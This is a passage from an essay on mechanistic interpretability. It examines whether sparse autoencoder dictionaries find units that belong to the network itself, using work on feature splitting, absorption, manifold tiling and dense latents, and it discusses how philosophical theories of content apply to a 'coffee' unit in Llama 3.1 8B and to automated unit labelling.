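Many of the unshared entries make sense to people. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and that description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its partner in the other dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction and fired on fragments of longer, often foreign, words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have thought of the first label. But on average, entries that appeared in more dictionaries scored better.

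Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide the activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

### Splitting and combining

The division also varies with the size of the dictionary. One small dictionary had a single entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger one had three entries, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. It would not suggest that the division depends on the tool if larger dictionaries only subdivided the entries in smaller ones.

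In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested that idea on eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 entries, and two for Gemma 2 2B. They inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured whether the smaller one then rebuilt the activations better. If it did, the entry carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. The 1,536-entry dictionary had 657 entries with no close counterpart in the 768-entry one, including an entry for the phrase "make sure".

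Other entries in the larger dictionaries each resembled several entries in the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with objects that have one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary can have six entries, one for each colour and shape, and use two per object, or it can have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use one per object. As with "bridges in French", the SAE's penalty favours the combined entries if the dictionary has room for them.

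The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues doesn't rule out the nine. Its richness condition requires that, for any two features, there are inputs on which only those two are active. No input here activates both "red" and "blue", because each object has only one colour.

To look for such combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a 49,152-entry dictionary instead of on activations. The second SAE rewrote each direction as a sum of about four directions from a list of 2,304. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with "E". Given only the descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry from five options 73 per cent of the time.

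Larger dictionaries therefore don't approach a list of indivisible units. But the parts may be no more basic than the wholes, because someone also chose the second SAE's size and its limit on active entries. Its parts explain only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, and whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may lie in the unexplained 45 per cent. The entry for the Android operating system had "Californian cities" among its parts, which sounds more like an association than a component.

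Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size that suits the task. They remain unsure whether a privileged set of units exists.

### "Starts with S", except "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a kind of splitting that makes labels wrong. They studied how Gemma 2 2B represents a word's first letter, a property with an undisputed right answer. One unit in layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S". It fired on most such words but not on "short". A second unit, which fired on "short" and "SHORT", represented the initial S there instead.

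The second unit's direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction that a probe had found. The component was about a fifth as large as the first unit's, but the second unit fired about five times as strongly on "short", so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching off the second unit hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other unit. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the unit's direction beforehand, switching the unit off had no significant effect.

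The SAE's penalty explains this too. One merged entry for "short" costs less than two separate ones, so the general entry stays silent.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four entries recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the entry for the more general feature stopped firing when both were present. Every SAE they tested on a language model also showed absorption, which was more common in SAEs that had more entries or allowed fewer to be active at once.

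A label such as "starts with S" can fit every example listed for a unit and still hide arbitrary exceptions, such as the word "short". These exceptions come from the sparse autoencoder (SAE), since the model could correctly name the first letter of "short".

### Hierarchies that depend on the method

Absorption should make it hard to recover a hierarchy such as "bird" above "chicken". Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six types of SAE on three vision networks. For most types, they placed one unit above another if the higher unit was active in at least about 90 per cent of the cases where the lower one was. One type has its hierarchy built in.

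The table shows the results for CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Each SAE had about 6,100 units.

| Type of SAE | Units in the hierarchy | Groups of a parent and its children | Units at the third level or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, fixed number of active entries | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Separate penalties for groups of entries | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
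| Nested limits on active entries | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Built-in hierarchy | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Entries chosen one after another | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All six tools were applied to the same activations, so the differences in their results come from the tools. Repeating the training with different random starts changed the numbers little, so a stable result can still depend on the tool. The other two networks showed a broadly similar pattern.

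Even when a general unit and a specific one were both active, the general unit's response was often weaker when the specific unit's was stronger. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. The built-in hierarchy kept general units from becoming inactive, but its child units were often more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning.

Some hierarchies do seem to reflect the network. One SAE trained on CLIP grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool". They look different, but CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for them.

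### Tiles on a circle

So far, the dictionaries have differed in how they group properties that might be distinct. Some properties vary continuously and have no distinct values. A concept manifold is a curve or curved surface in activation space along which such a property varies.

Suppose a network represents wind direction as a point on a circle, with north at 0 degrees and east at 90. An SAE with six entries places them 60 degrees apart and represents each wind using only the nearest entry, so the entry at 0 degrees covers winds from 330 to 30 degrees. With twelve entries placed 30 degrees apart, the entry at 0 covers only winds from 345 to 15 degrees. The table shows which entry is active for three winds.

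| Wind from | Six entries | Twelve entries |
|---|---|---|
| 350° | entry at 0° | entry at 0° |
| 20° | entry at 0° | entry at 30° |
| 40° | entry at 60° | entry at 30° |

A dictionary with six entries groups the wind from 20 degrees with the one from 350, while a dictionary with twelve groups it with the one from 40. None of the six old boundaries, at 30, 90, 150 degrees and so on, is among the twelve new ones, so the larger dictionary doesn't just subdivide the old classes. A different random start could rotate all the boundaries again, but the circle stays the same in every case.

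This is called tiling, and training rewards it because smaller tiles fit the curve better. At the edge of a tile, the rebuilt point is 0.5 away from the true one with six entries and 0.26 with twelve. Four entries pointing north, east, south and west could rebuild every point exactly, but most wind directions would need two of them at once.

Each tile looks like a category. In the six-entry dictionary, the entry at 0 degrees has strength 1 for a wind from due north, 0.87 just before 30 degrees, and zero just after. Someone who read its examples would find only northerly winds, and the label "north wind" would predict nearly every firing. The sudden drop at 30 degrees comes from the rule that only one entry may be active, not from the activations, which are exactly as close together for 29 and 31 degrees as for 9 and 11.

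SAEs without such a rule still draw boundaries. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that an entry in the simplest kind of SAE fires for all activations on one side of a flat boundary, which cuts an arc off a circle. They also prove a limit that holds for any dictionary size. Suppose that calm weather sits at the centre of the circle of winds. If several entries each fire for every wind, they must also fire for calm, because the centre lies on the same side of each boundary as the circle. So requiring several entries to fire together can't separate "windy" from "calm".

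Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 entries on points from a real circle of this kind. Each entry learned to fire on an arc, and the loss kept falling slightly as they added dozens of entries. Dividing a shape this way could use up a dictionary's entries. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million entries found only 3 million features because most of the entries went to a single common surface.

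However, when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile the surface, and extra entries soon stopped helping. Michaud and colleagues don't know which case is closer to real networks.

### Curves in a language model

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for tiling in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentences that differed mainly in one property, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with the temperature varied. The activations for temperatures and ages lay along lines, those for days of the week around a circle, and those for years along a helix. Moving an activation along one of these curves changed the model's predictions smoothly, for example from "cold" towards "warm".

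Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for a dictionary to represent such a curve or surface:

- In capture, a small fixed group of entries rebuilds every point on it.
- In shattering, different entries cover separate regions, as in the example of the wind.
- In dilution, many entries with overlapping regions share the work, and no small group is enough.

They trained five types of SAE, with 32,768 or 65,536 entries, and found mostly dilution. Even the best small groups of entries left much of each surface unexplained, and adding entries kept helping well past the number of dimensions the surface occupied. Individual units still responded mainly to limited regions of a surface. Some responded mainly to one day of the week. Among the units that responded to years, some marked the decade and others fired on years with the same last digit.

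These examples aren't equally strong evidence against categories. There is no day between Wednesday and Thursday, so seven real classes could also lie around a circle. The researchers constructed the activations that form the smooth path between them. The units for last digits may also reflect a sharp division, because Llama 3's tokenizer splits "1987" into the tokens "198" and "7". Temperature is a better example of a property without natural divisions.

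The most useful result comes from Bhalla and colleagues' comparison of SAEs. The SAEs' individual directions matched poorly, as Paulo and Belrose would expect, but the comparison found close agreement in how the dictionaries responded to points on one particular surface. The SAEs had divided the surface differently while preserving its shape. This would explain at least some of the instability between random starts, since a circle can be divided into arcs from any starting point.

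If so, the surface is more likely than any of its tiles to be something the network has. To find surfaces without knowing them in advance, Bhalla and colleagues estimated how much each unit's firing raises or lowers the chance that another fires, after accounting for the other units. Groups of strongly linked units recovered the surfaces for temperature and colour. They also revealed a surface that nobody had been looking for, which tracked the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

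### Units that are active much of the time

A unit that fires on one token in a million at least picks out a small class. *Dense* units, which fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, are harder to read as categories, and researchers have often suspected they are artifacts of training.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) took activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed all the directions that the dense units used, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense units. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of other units, dense units appeared again, so something in the activations causes them.

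The division into units still depends partly on the SAE. Most units that fired on more than 30 per cent of tokens had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction. A unit's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two units to represent a single scale that runs both ways from a middle point. Labelling the two separately makes one scale look like two categories.

Sun and colleagues found that some dense units track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, a quantity that has some value for every token. Other dense units affect how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens.

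The strangest units seem to change their meaning from one text to the next. In one text, a pair of units in layer 12 separated facts about casinos from a search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. The researchers steered the model along this pair and asked another language model which unit's examples the continuation resembled. The answer was "unclear" 4 per cent of the time when the examples came from the same text, and 71 per cent of the time when they came from other texts.

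These units may work like the words "the former" and "the latter", which help a reader keep two things apart without naming either. If so, no single topic would be a correct label for them. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the units represent a general property that is just hard to describe, and they explain fewer than half of the dense units they found.

### Adding on a clock face

Even a complete and stable list of input classes could leave out what a network uses to compute. The best-understood example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small network does this with 113 numbers instead of 12.

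The network represents each number as an angle, by its sine and cosine. It then combines these according to the rules

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b

On a clock with 12 hours, each hour is 30 degrees, so nine is 270 degrees and five is 150. The first rule gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The network scores each possible answer by how close its angle is to 60 degrees.

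The cosine of nine is a quantity, not a class that nine belongs to. Every number has a cosine, and the calculation needs its exact value. The network also uses several versions of the circle with larger steps. If each hour is 150 degrees instead of 30, the cosine is highest for 12, followed by 5 and 7. An interpreter who saw only these strongest examples might conclude that the unit mixes unrelated numbers.

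An SAE with one entry for every number could perfectly rebuild the network's representation of its inputs. Each entry would be a flawless category with an obvious label, but the list wouldn't explain how the network adds. It could still help researchers check the network's answers case by case.

This tiny network was trained on one task and proves only that a network can work this way. Its answers are also distinct, so the same network can compute with graded quantities and then output a category.

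### Whether better tools would agree

Some of the disagreement may come from badly chosen settings. By the recovery principle, a dictionary that is too small is only guaranteed to find the most common features. But if size were the only problem, larger dictionaries should agree more, and Paulo and Belrose found that they agree less. This may be because larger dictionaries include rarer features, which have fewer examples. Consistent with this, Paulo and Belrose found that the entries that fired least often were the least likely to be shared, and that longer training increased the overlap.

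The division also depends on how an SAE limits its active entries. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on total strength agreed more with each other than those with a fixed number of active entries. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used such a penalty and smaller dictionaries found that more than 90 per cent of entries were shared. Bhalla and colleagues also built artificial activations, each the sum of points from four known surfaces. SAEs captured these surfaces best with an intermediate limit on active entries.

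So the 30 per cent figure for Llama 3 does not measure how undivided that network is. A tool can also fail when there are definite features to find. Chanin and colleagues built artificial data with four such features, and the SAE still got one of them wrong.

To show that a representation is undivided, a researcher would have to show that the competing divisions are equally good. Even if two divisions reconstruct the activations equally well, one might predict much better what the network does when someone changes its activations. The seed experiments didn't compare dictionaries on these predictions. Agreement between dictionaries would also need checking, for instance against SAEs trained on a network with random weights.

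### Telling tiles from true units

Temperature would make a good test case. A researcher could train many SAEs with different sizes and random seeds, and record the temperatures at which each SAE switches from one unit to another. If the SAE creates the divisions, these temperatures should differ between SAEs, and the network's activations should change evenly across them. If the divisions are already in the network, the temperatures should stay the same, perhaps at the freezing point of water. The network's activations should jump there, and later layers should respond similarly to temperatures on the same side of the jump.

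Fixed boundaries alone would not show that the division comes from the network. An SAE fits common inputs best, so it might always put a tile around 70 degrees because people write about 70 degrees more often than 67. To rule this out, the researcher would have to vary how often each temperature occurs in the SAE's training data and see whether the boundaries move.

Finding that neighbouring units suppress one another would not be enough either. Bhalla and colleagues treat this as a sign of tiling, but real categories can also exclude one another, as Wednesday and Thursday do.

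The numbers around 10 would be a useful comparison, because Cacioli found a jump in the activations there without using an SAE. If dictionaries of every size put a boundary between 9 and 10 but divided the numbers from 10 to 20 in different places, the first boundary would come from the network, while the others would be produced by the dictionaries.

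## What settles which content a unit has

If every dictionary trained on a network contained the same unit with the same boundaries, the unit would probably belong to the network rather than to the tool. Someone would still have to work out what it represents. In the earlier example, where every dog wore a collar, nobody doubted that the neuron existed, but it could have represented either dogs or collars.

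### Horses, rabbits and emeralds

Philosophers have long argued about what gives thoughts and words their content. Jerry Fodor thought that being caused by dogs is not enough to make a thought about dogs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains why. In poor light, a horse may cause the same brain state as a dog. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and the person who took the horse for a dog made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or". The same problem arises for a unit that fires on both "coffee" and "coffin". If its causes settle its content, the unit means "coffee or coffin" and can never misfire.

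W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "attached rabbit parts", since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine held that even complete knowledge of the speaker's behaviour would not settle which translation is right, and that no further fact would either. A unit that fires on every mention of coffee in every language raises a similar problem, because "coffee" and "a word that means coffee" predict exactly the same firings.

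Nelson Goodman's puzzle is about generalizing from examined cases to new ones. Goodman defined "grue" to cover green things examined before some future date and blue things not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald not examined by that date would have to be blue to be grue. Similarly, if a unit has fired on coffee in a thousand test passages, that record fits both the label "coffee" and the label "coffee in those thousand passages, and coffins everywhere else".

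Any finite set of examples leaves room for rival classes that fit it equally well. Suppose there are 30 words and an interpreter has tested ten of them. Each of the other 20 may or may not make the unit fire, so 2²⁰ classes, or about a million, agree with the results so far. Nearly all of these are arbitrary lists, and the interpreter will sensibly prefer a class with a short name, but training isn't guaranteed to produce units for such classes.

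Some rivals are much less far-fetched than Goodman's. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes a researcher who uses photographs of basketballs to find a network's direction for "basketball". If the basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction may stand for "orange" instead. *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) discusses a network trained to detect stop signs. The network may respond to a complicated property of photographs, S, that no human language has a word for. The training shows only that most of the photographs with stop signs have S and most of the others lack it. Two networks trained on the same photographs can classify new ones differently, in which case at least one of them must be responding to something other than stop signs.

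### The coffee unit

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt found a real case of this kind in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026). They examined published SAEs for the language model Llama 3.1 8B, one for each of its 32 layers, with about 32,000 units each. Another language model, o4-mini, had written the labels. More than 150 labels mention coffee, and three are simply "references to coffee". One of these belongs to unit 30,028 in layer 29, close to the model's output.

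Ronge and colleagues gave Llama a short text about coffee shops and funerals, and the unit fired on "coff" at the start of both "coffeeshop" and "coffin". It did not respond to the coffee terms in another passage, about a barista, espresso and cappuccinos. That passage includes the word "coffee", but Llama receives "coffee" as a single token, so there was no separate "coff" token to respond to. Elsewhere, Ronge and colleagues describe the unit as firing on coffee terms as well, but the barista passage does not support that description.

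They then steered the model by adding a multiple of the unit's direction to its activations:

| Prompt | Steering | How the model continued |
|---|---|---|
| "…at the funeral, five people lowered the" | none | "coffin into the grave" |
| the same | −20 | "casket into the ground" |
| "My favorite drink is" | none, or up to +5 | a margarita |
| the same | +10 | coffee, usually black |
| the same | +50 | coffee, then nonsense ending in "Coffe Coffe Coffe" |

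The other two units labelled "references to coffee" were in layers 19 and 6. At +5, the layer 19 unit already produced sensible sentences about drinking coffee, while the layer 6 unit did little more than repeat the word "coffee".

Ronge and colleagues conclude that the unit in layer 29 refers to the token "coff" and not to coffee. They say the same of a unit labelled "Morocco", which also fired on "morals" and "morsels". Steering with that unit changed "Algeria" to "Morocco" in one answer and filled another with the word "morning". They think such cases undermine the claim that SAEs extract human concepts. They recommend focusing less on what a unit represents and more on how reliably researchers can predict the effects of changing it, much as regulators approve a drug on evidence of its effects without fully understanding how it works.

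The study collects examples, as its authors acknowledge, so it does not show how common such units are. It also found units whose labels fitted well, including one for regret and mourning.

### Three candidate contents

The unit in layer 29 might represent coffee, the letters "coff", or the disjunction "coffee or coffins". Each candidate predicts a different pattern of firing:

| Input | Coffee | The letters "coff" | Coffee or coffins | Result |
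|---|---|---|---|---|
| "coffin" | silent | fires | fires | fired |
| "espresso" | fires | silent | fires | silent |
| "casket" | silent | silent | fires | not reported |
| "coffer" (a strongbox) | silent | fires | silent | not reported |

The letters "coff" are the best description so far, but they don't fit perfectly, because the unit doesn't seem to activate when "coffee" is a single token. A language model receives tokens, not letters, so "the token *coff*" is a better description of what activates the unit. The disjunction is also consistent with the espresso test if it is about words, since the unit might represent either of two words rather than either of two things. Distinguishing that version from the token would require testing a word like "coffer".

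Someone could still argue that the unit represents coffee but makes mistakes, such as firing on coffins and failing to fire on espresso. But if enough mistakes are allowed, any content could be assigned to any unit. A theory of content therefore has to explain which responses are mistakes.

### What causes the activation

The causal theory can't explain how a unit could be mistaken, as Fodor pointed out. Coffins also activate the unit, so the theory implies that it represents coffee or coffins and that none of its firings is a mistake. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts three requirements from earlier work by Harding: an activation represents something only if it carries information about it, the system uses that information, and the activation could misrepresent it. The causes of an activation, which are all the causal theory considers,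 are relevant only to the first requirement.

Fodor also noted that many links connect a dog to a brain state, including the light the dog reflects and the image on the retina, and that causation alone does not determine that the brain state represents the dog. The chain is longer in a language model. Somebody drank coffee and wrote about it, a program split the text into tokens, and the tokens activated the unit. If the nearest cause determines the content, then every unit in a model that reads only text represents tokens. That may be right for the "coff" unit, but it would also make nearly every other label wrong, including labels for units that respond to the same subject in several languages.

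Measuring correlations more carefully doesn't help settle what a unit represents. Researchers sometimes compare networks by testing whether inputs that produce similar activations in one also do so in the other, and take close agreement as a sign that the networks represent the same reality. Landau and Keren object that this can show that two networks organise information alike, but not what any state in either of them represents. For example, both networks could have a unit for "coff" that is labelled "coffee".

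### What training selected the unit for

According to teleosemantics, a theory the philosopher Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, a state's function determines its content, and its history determines its function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping helped animals with hearts survive. Similarly, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. If its function is to indicate dogs and a horse triggers it, it misrepresents the horse as a dog.

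In a network, training takes the place of evolution. Llama's training kept the changes to its weights that improved its predictions of the next token. Recognising "coff" helps with this, because only a few endings can follow it. Recognising coffee as a topic would also help, by predicting "cup" or "roast", but a unit selected for that ought to respond to a passage about espresso. So under teleosemantics, the unit's content is probably the token. But this is inferred from how the unit behaves now, because nobody has traced how it developed.

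Llama's training shaped the activations, and the SAE's separate training then chose the unit's direction. If the unit's function comes from the SAE's training, that function is to help rebuild activations with few units, which has nothing to do with coffee or spelling. Teleosemantics therefore has to apply to a direction in the network itself, but some SAE directions, such as the tiles on a circle, may not correspond to anything the network's training selected.

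A unit's history can also fail to settle its content. Philosophers often discuss a frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing. In the frog's pond such things are nearly always flies, so evolution favoured catching flies and snapping at dark specks equally. The network whose training dogs all wore collars has the same problem, because training would have rewarded responding to dogs and responding to collars equally.

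*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) adds that teleosemantics works only for a system that already makes organised use of its states, so it cannot explain how the first representations arose. This limit doesn't prevent us from labelling units in a trained network, where later layers already use earlier ones. But it does mean that a unit's history can't replace an account of how later layers use it.

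The best-known objection to teleosemantics is Donald Davidson's story of Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of a living person. The copy talks and acts like the original, but teleosemantics implies that its thoughts are not about anything, because it has no history. The equivalent for networks would be a program that wrote random numbers to a file and happened to produce Llama's exact weights. Every experiment on this copy would give the same results as on Llama. It would be odd if "coff" were the right label for a unit in Llama but no label were right for the same unit in the copy.

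Shea replies that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but would acquire it as Swampman learned from successes and failures. The functions that matter can come from learning or design as well as from evolution, so the reply can also apply to networks. The accidental copy of Llama would not acquire settled content this way unless someone trained it further, because a network normally stops learning once its training ends.

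### What later layers do with it

If Swampman does have thoughts, content must depend on what a state does now. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) quotes Daniel Dennett's version of this idea, that the content of a state "must be a function of its function in the system". Mistakes are possible on this view. If the unit fired on "coffin" and later layers then made words such as "roast" and "cup" more likely, the firing would be functioning as a sign of coffee, and it would be reasonable to call it a mistake.

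The funeral prompt suggests this isn't what happens. With the unit turned far down, the model still described a burial and only replaced "coffin" with a synonym that doesn't begin with "coff". If the unit had represented coffins, even as half of a disjunction, turning it down should have made the model less likely to mention a casket too.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. An SAE unit's strength is never negative, so steering at −20 puts the model in a state that the unit could never produce. Ronge and colleagues don't report whether the unit was active just before the model wrote "coffin". If it was inactive, the experiment shows what the direction can do to the output, but not what the model normally uses it for. A more direct test would be to switch the unit off while the model reads the "coff" in "coffin", and see whether the model gets worse at predicting the rest of the word.

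### Freiesleben's two conditions

Freiesleben combines cause and use. A part of a network represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

- The part activates when the input contains an instance of the concept.
- Removing or changing the part removes or changes the role that the concept plays in the network's prediction.

A unit represents addition, for example, if it is active whenever the network adds and removing it leaves the network unable to do ordinary sums.

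"Coffee" fails the first condition because the unit did not activate on espresso or cappuccino. It arguably meets the second, since steering at +10 turned a margarita into coffee. "Coffee or coffins" fails the first condition for the same reason, and the casket example counts against it on the second. The token "coff" meets the first condition in every example that Ronge and colleagues give. It also fits the disappearance of "coffin", but it doesn't fully explain the drink prompt, where steering produced "coffee", which has its own token in Llama. When steered, the unit seems to promote words that begin with "coff", however the model divides them into tokens.

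The two conditions rule out many possible contents, but they can't separate concepts that always occur together. If every basketball in a network's inputs is orange, one unit could meet both conditions for "basketball" and also for "orange".

A unit may also fail the second condition because other units do the same job. Freiesleben discusses a vision network in which researchers had matched up to 37 units to "airplane". When researchers removed units from such networks, performance on the matching class fell by only about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that the individual units don't represent the concept. But if two people are holding up a table and one lets go, the table may stay up even though both were holding it. To rule out this kind of sharing, researchers would have to remove all the units matched to a concept at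 once.

### When cause and use come apart

The coffee unit responds to one token and promotes several words. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) give a general reason to expect such mismatches. Some features describe the input, such as "apple", and others describe the output, such as "open mouth", which in an animal would be a command to a muscle. Still others, such as "food and hunger", belong to the processing in between. Wattenberg and Viégas suspect that features are sometimes hard to interpret because people look for their meaning in the input when the features are about something else.

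They also show how a direction that is good for predicting what a network will do could be bad for controlling it. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to the activation for each token:

new activation = *t* + *Ap*

Here *t* is the old activation for the current token, *p* is the one for the previous token, and *A* is a fixed transformation that keeps the two separate. If toxic language had the direction *v* before this layer, it has two directions afterwards, *v* when the current word is toxic and *Av* when the previous word was. Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on the last word of each text, which is always harmless. The probe will find *Av*, and it may predict toxic text very well. But if later layers depend more on *v*, removing *Av* will do little to stop the model from writing such text. This example is hypothetical, but Wattenberg and Viégas cite several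 experiments in which the best direction for predicting behaviour was not the best one for steering it.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how consistent a unit's effects are, using three kinds of SAE trained on one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They removed a unit in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed each time. If a unit always affects the output the same way, these changes should point in roughly the same direction.

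Hoang and colleagues compared two groups of units. *Value-like* units are tied to fixed information, such as which country a city is in. *Pointer-like* units are tied to an operation on whatever the text contains. In one task for finding pointer-like units, the model reads a series of random words, then reads part of the series again and has to give the word that came next the first time. The researchers selected units that were active in at least 90 per cent of such a task's examples, whatever the words were.

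In a task where certain random words stood for an arbitrary answer, removing nine of these units together cut the model's accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine other units that were about equally active left it at 93.6 per cent on average. But of the 239 pointer-like units selected across all tasks and SAEs, only three had effects that pointed consistently in one direction. Of the 10,632 value-like units with enough data, 25 did, although 14 to 36 per cent, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, such as staying within a few directions.

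The pointer-like units may still have definite content. A unit that helps with copying has to favour "apple" in one text and "car" in another, so its effects on the output should vary even if its job is always the same. The best label would name the operation, which an interpreter could easily miss by looking only at the words that activate the unit or only at the words it promotes. The measurements also come from a single layer of a single model and cover only the next token, so they would miss any steady effect a unit has later in the text.

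### Whether the content is only "as if"

All these theories assume that there is a content to find. On a more sceptical view, content is a convenient way for people to describe a network, and nothing in the network makes one description true. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) traces a version of this view to John Searle. A string of bits can stand for a number, a letter or a shade of grey, and its meaning depends entirely on the program that reads it. The paper argues that the brain states behind conscious experience must be different, since the state of seeing a red square could not also be the state of seeing a green triangle. It proposes that a state's relations to other states might settle its content without an outside reader. That may be true of brains, but the argument starts from conscious experience, so it gives no reason to think that a network's states are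 unambiguous unless the network is conscious.

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, defends the more moderate position that a network as a whole can represent something even if its parts do not. Physicists, for example, have modelled fluids as points on a grid that change in discrete steps. The grid reproduces the large-scale flow of a real fluid, but its points and edges do not describe what the fluid is made of. Duede argues that the evidence does not justify a general belief that units or layers represent individual aspects of the world. This is a good reason not to assume that every unit has a content, but there can still be strong evidence that particular units do, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

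Cappelen and Dever consider a proposal to do without content. We could treat the output of a stop-sign detector as evidence of a stop sign, as smoke is evidence of fire, without holding that the output means anything. They reply that this works only if we can expect the correlation to continue. If the detector actually responds to some other property that stop signs usually have, a few strips of coloured tape could break the correlation. To know when to trust the detector, we need to know what it responds to, and Cappelen and Dever suspect that a full account of that would be close to a theory of content.

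Ronge and colleagues' advice to concentrate on the effects of steering faces a similar problem. They could test only a few prompts for each unit, so predicting the effects on other prompts requires generalising from those few. One could generalise to "coffee" or to "the token *coff*", and only the second predicts the casket.

The sceptic is right that Llama contains no explicit statement of what a unit means. But interpreters aren't free to choose any label they like, because a label implies predictions about what will activate the unit and what will happen when someone changes it. Several of the predictions implied by "coffee" were wrong. When we understand both what activates a unit and how the network later uses it, its function leaves few serious candidates for its content, but we don't yet understand the coffee unit that well.

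### What more data would settle

Much of the uncertainty about the coffee unit comes from a lack of evidence. Testing it on "coffer" and "casket" would take a few minutes and distinguish between the candidates in the table. Recording whether it is active just before the model writes "coffin" would show whether it normally helps choose that word. Similarly, testing with a photograph of a white basketball would help distinguish "basketball" from "orange".

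More data cannot rule out every rival "grue"-like interpretation of a unit's content, because some inputs will always be untested. The same is true of every generalisation in science, so this is no special reason to doubt that units have contents.

The neuron for dogs or collars is a harder case, because neither further tests of when it fires nor its training history would show which firings are correct. The way later layers use it might. If they use it to predict barking, "dog" is the better label, and if they use it to predict buckles, "collar" is. If they use it only to produce the answer "dog" for photographs like those in training, there may be nothing that settles which label is better, and further experiments on the network would not help.

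Other candidate contents fit every possible input and every possible use equally well. A unit might fire on the token "coff" and make the likely endings of the word more probable. One could describe it as representing "this token is *coff*" or "one of these endings comes next". The first describes the unit's input and the second its output, but both describe the same job, and no experiment could show which is the unit's real content. Quine's choice between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" is a more extreme case. Either description of the unit works for predicting what the network will do.

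No experiment on a network can show whether the units in the accidental copy of Llama have contents, because the copy and the original behave identically. The answer depends on whether history matters to content, which is a question about what we should mean by "represent".

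## How units are given labels

A language model wrote the label "references to coffee", because people don't have time to read examples for millions of units. Researchers have automated labelling in two ways. Older methods start with a list of categories and look for units that match them. In newer methods, a language model reads examples of what activates a unit and writes a free-form description of them. Both approaches make assumptions about what a unit can represent, and a label's sharp boundary may come from those assumptions.

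### Starting from a list

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, labels units in image networks. It needs a collection of photographs in which each region already has a word attached, such as "sky" or "car". The method has four steps:

- Run the photographs through the network and record where in each one the unit responds, and how strongly.
- Keep only the strongest responses, so that each photograph divides into a region where the unit is "on" and a region where it is "off".
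- For each word on the list, take the area that the "on" regions share with that word's regions, and divide it by the total area the two cover.
- Give the unit the word with the highest result.

The second step discards the information that would show whether a unit's response is graded. A unit whose response fades gradually and one whose response stops abruptly both end up with a sharp boundary wherever the researcher set the threshold.

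The last step assumes that the right word is on the list. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, applies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection that the best explanation in a limited set may still be a bad one.

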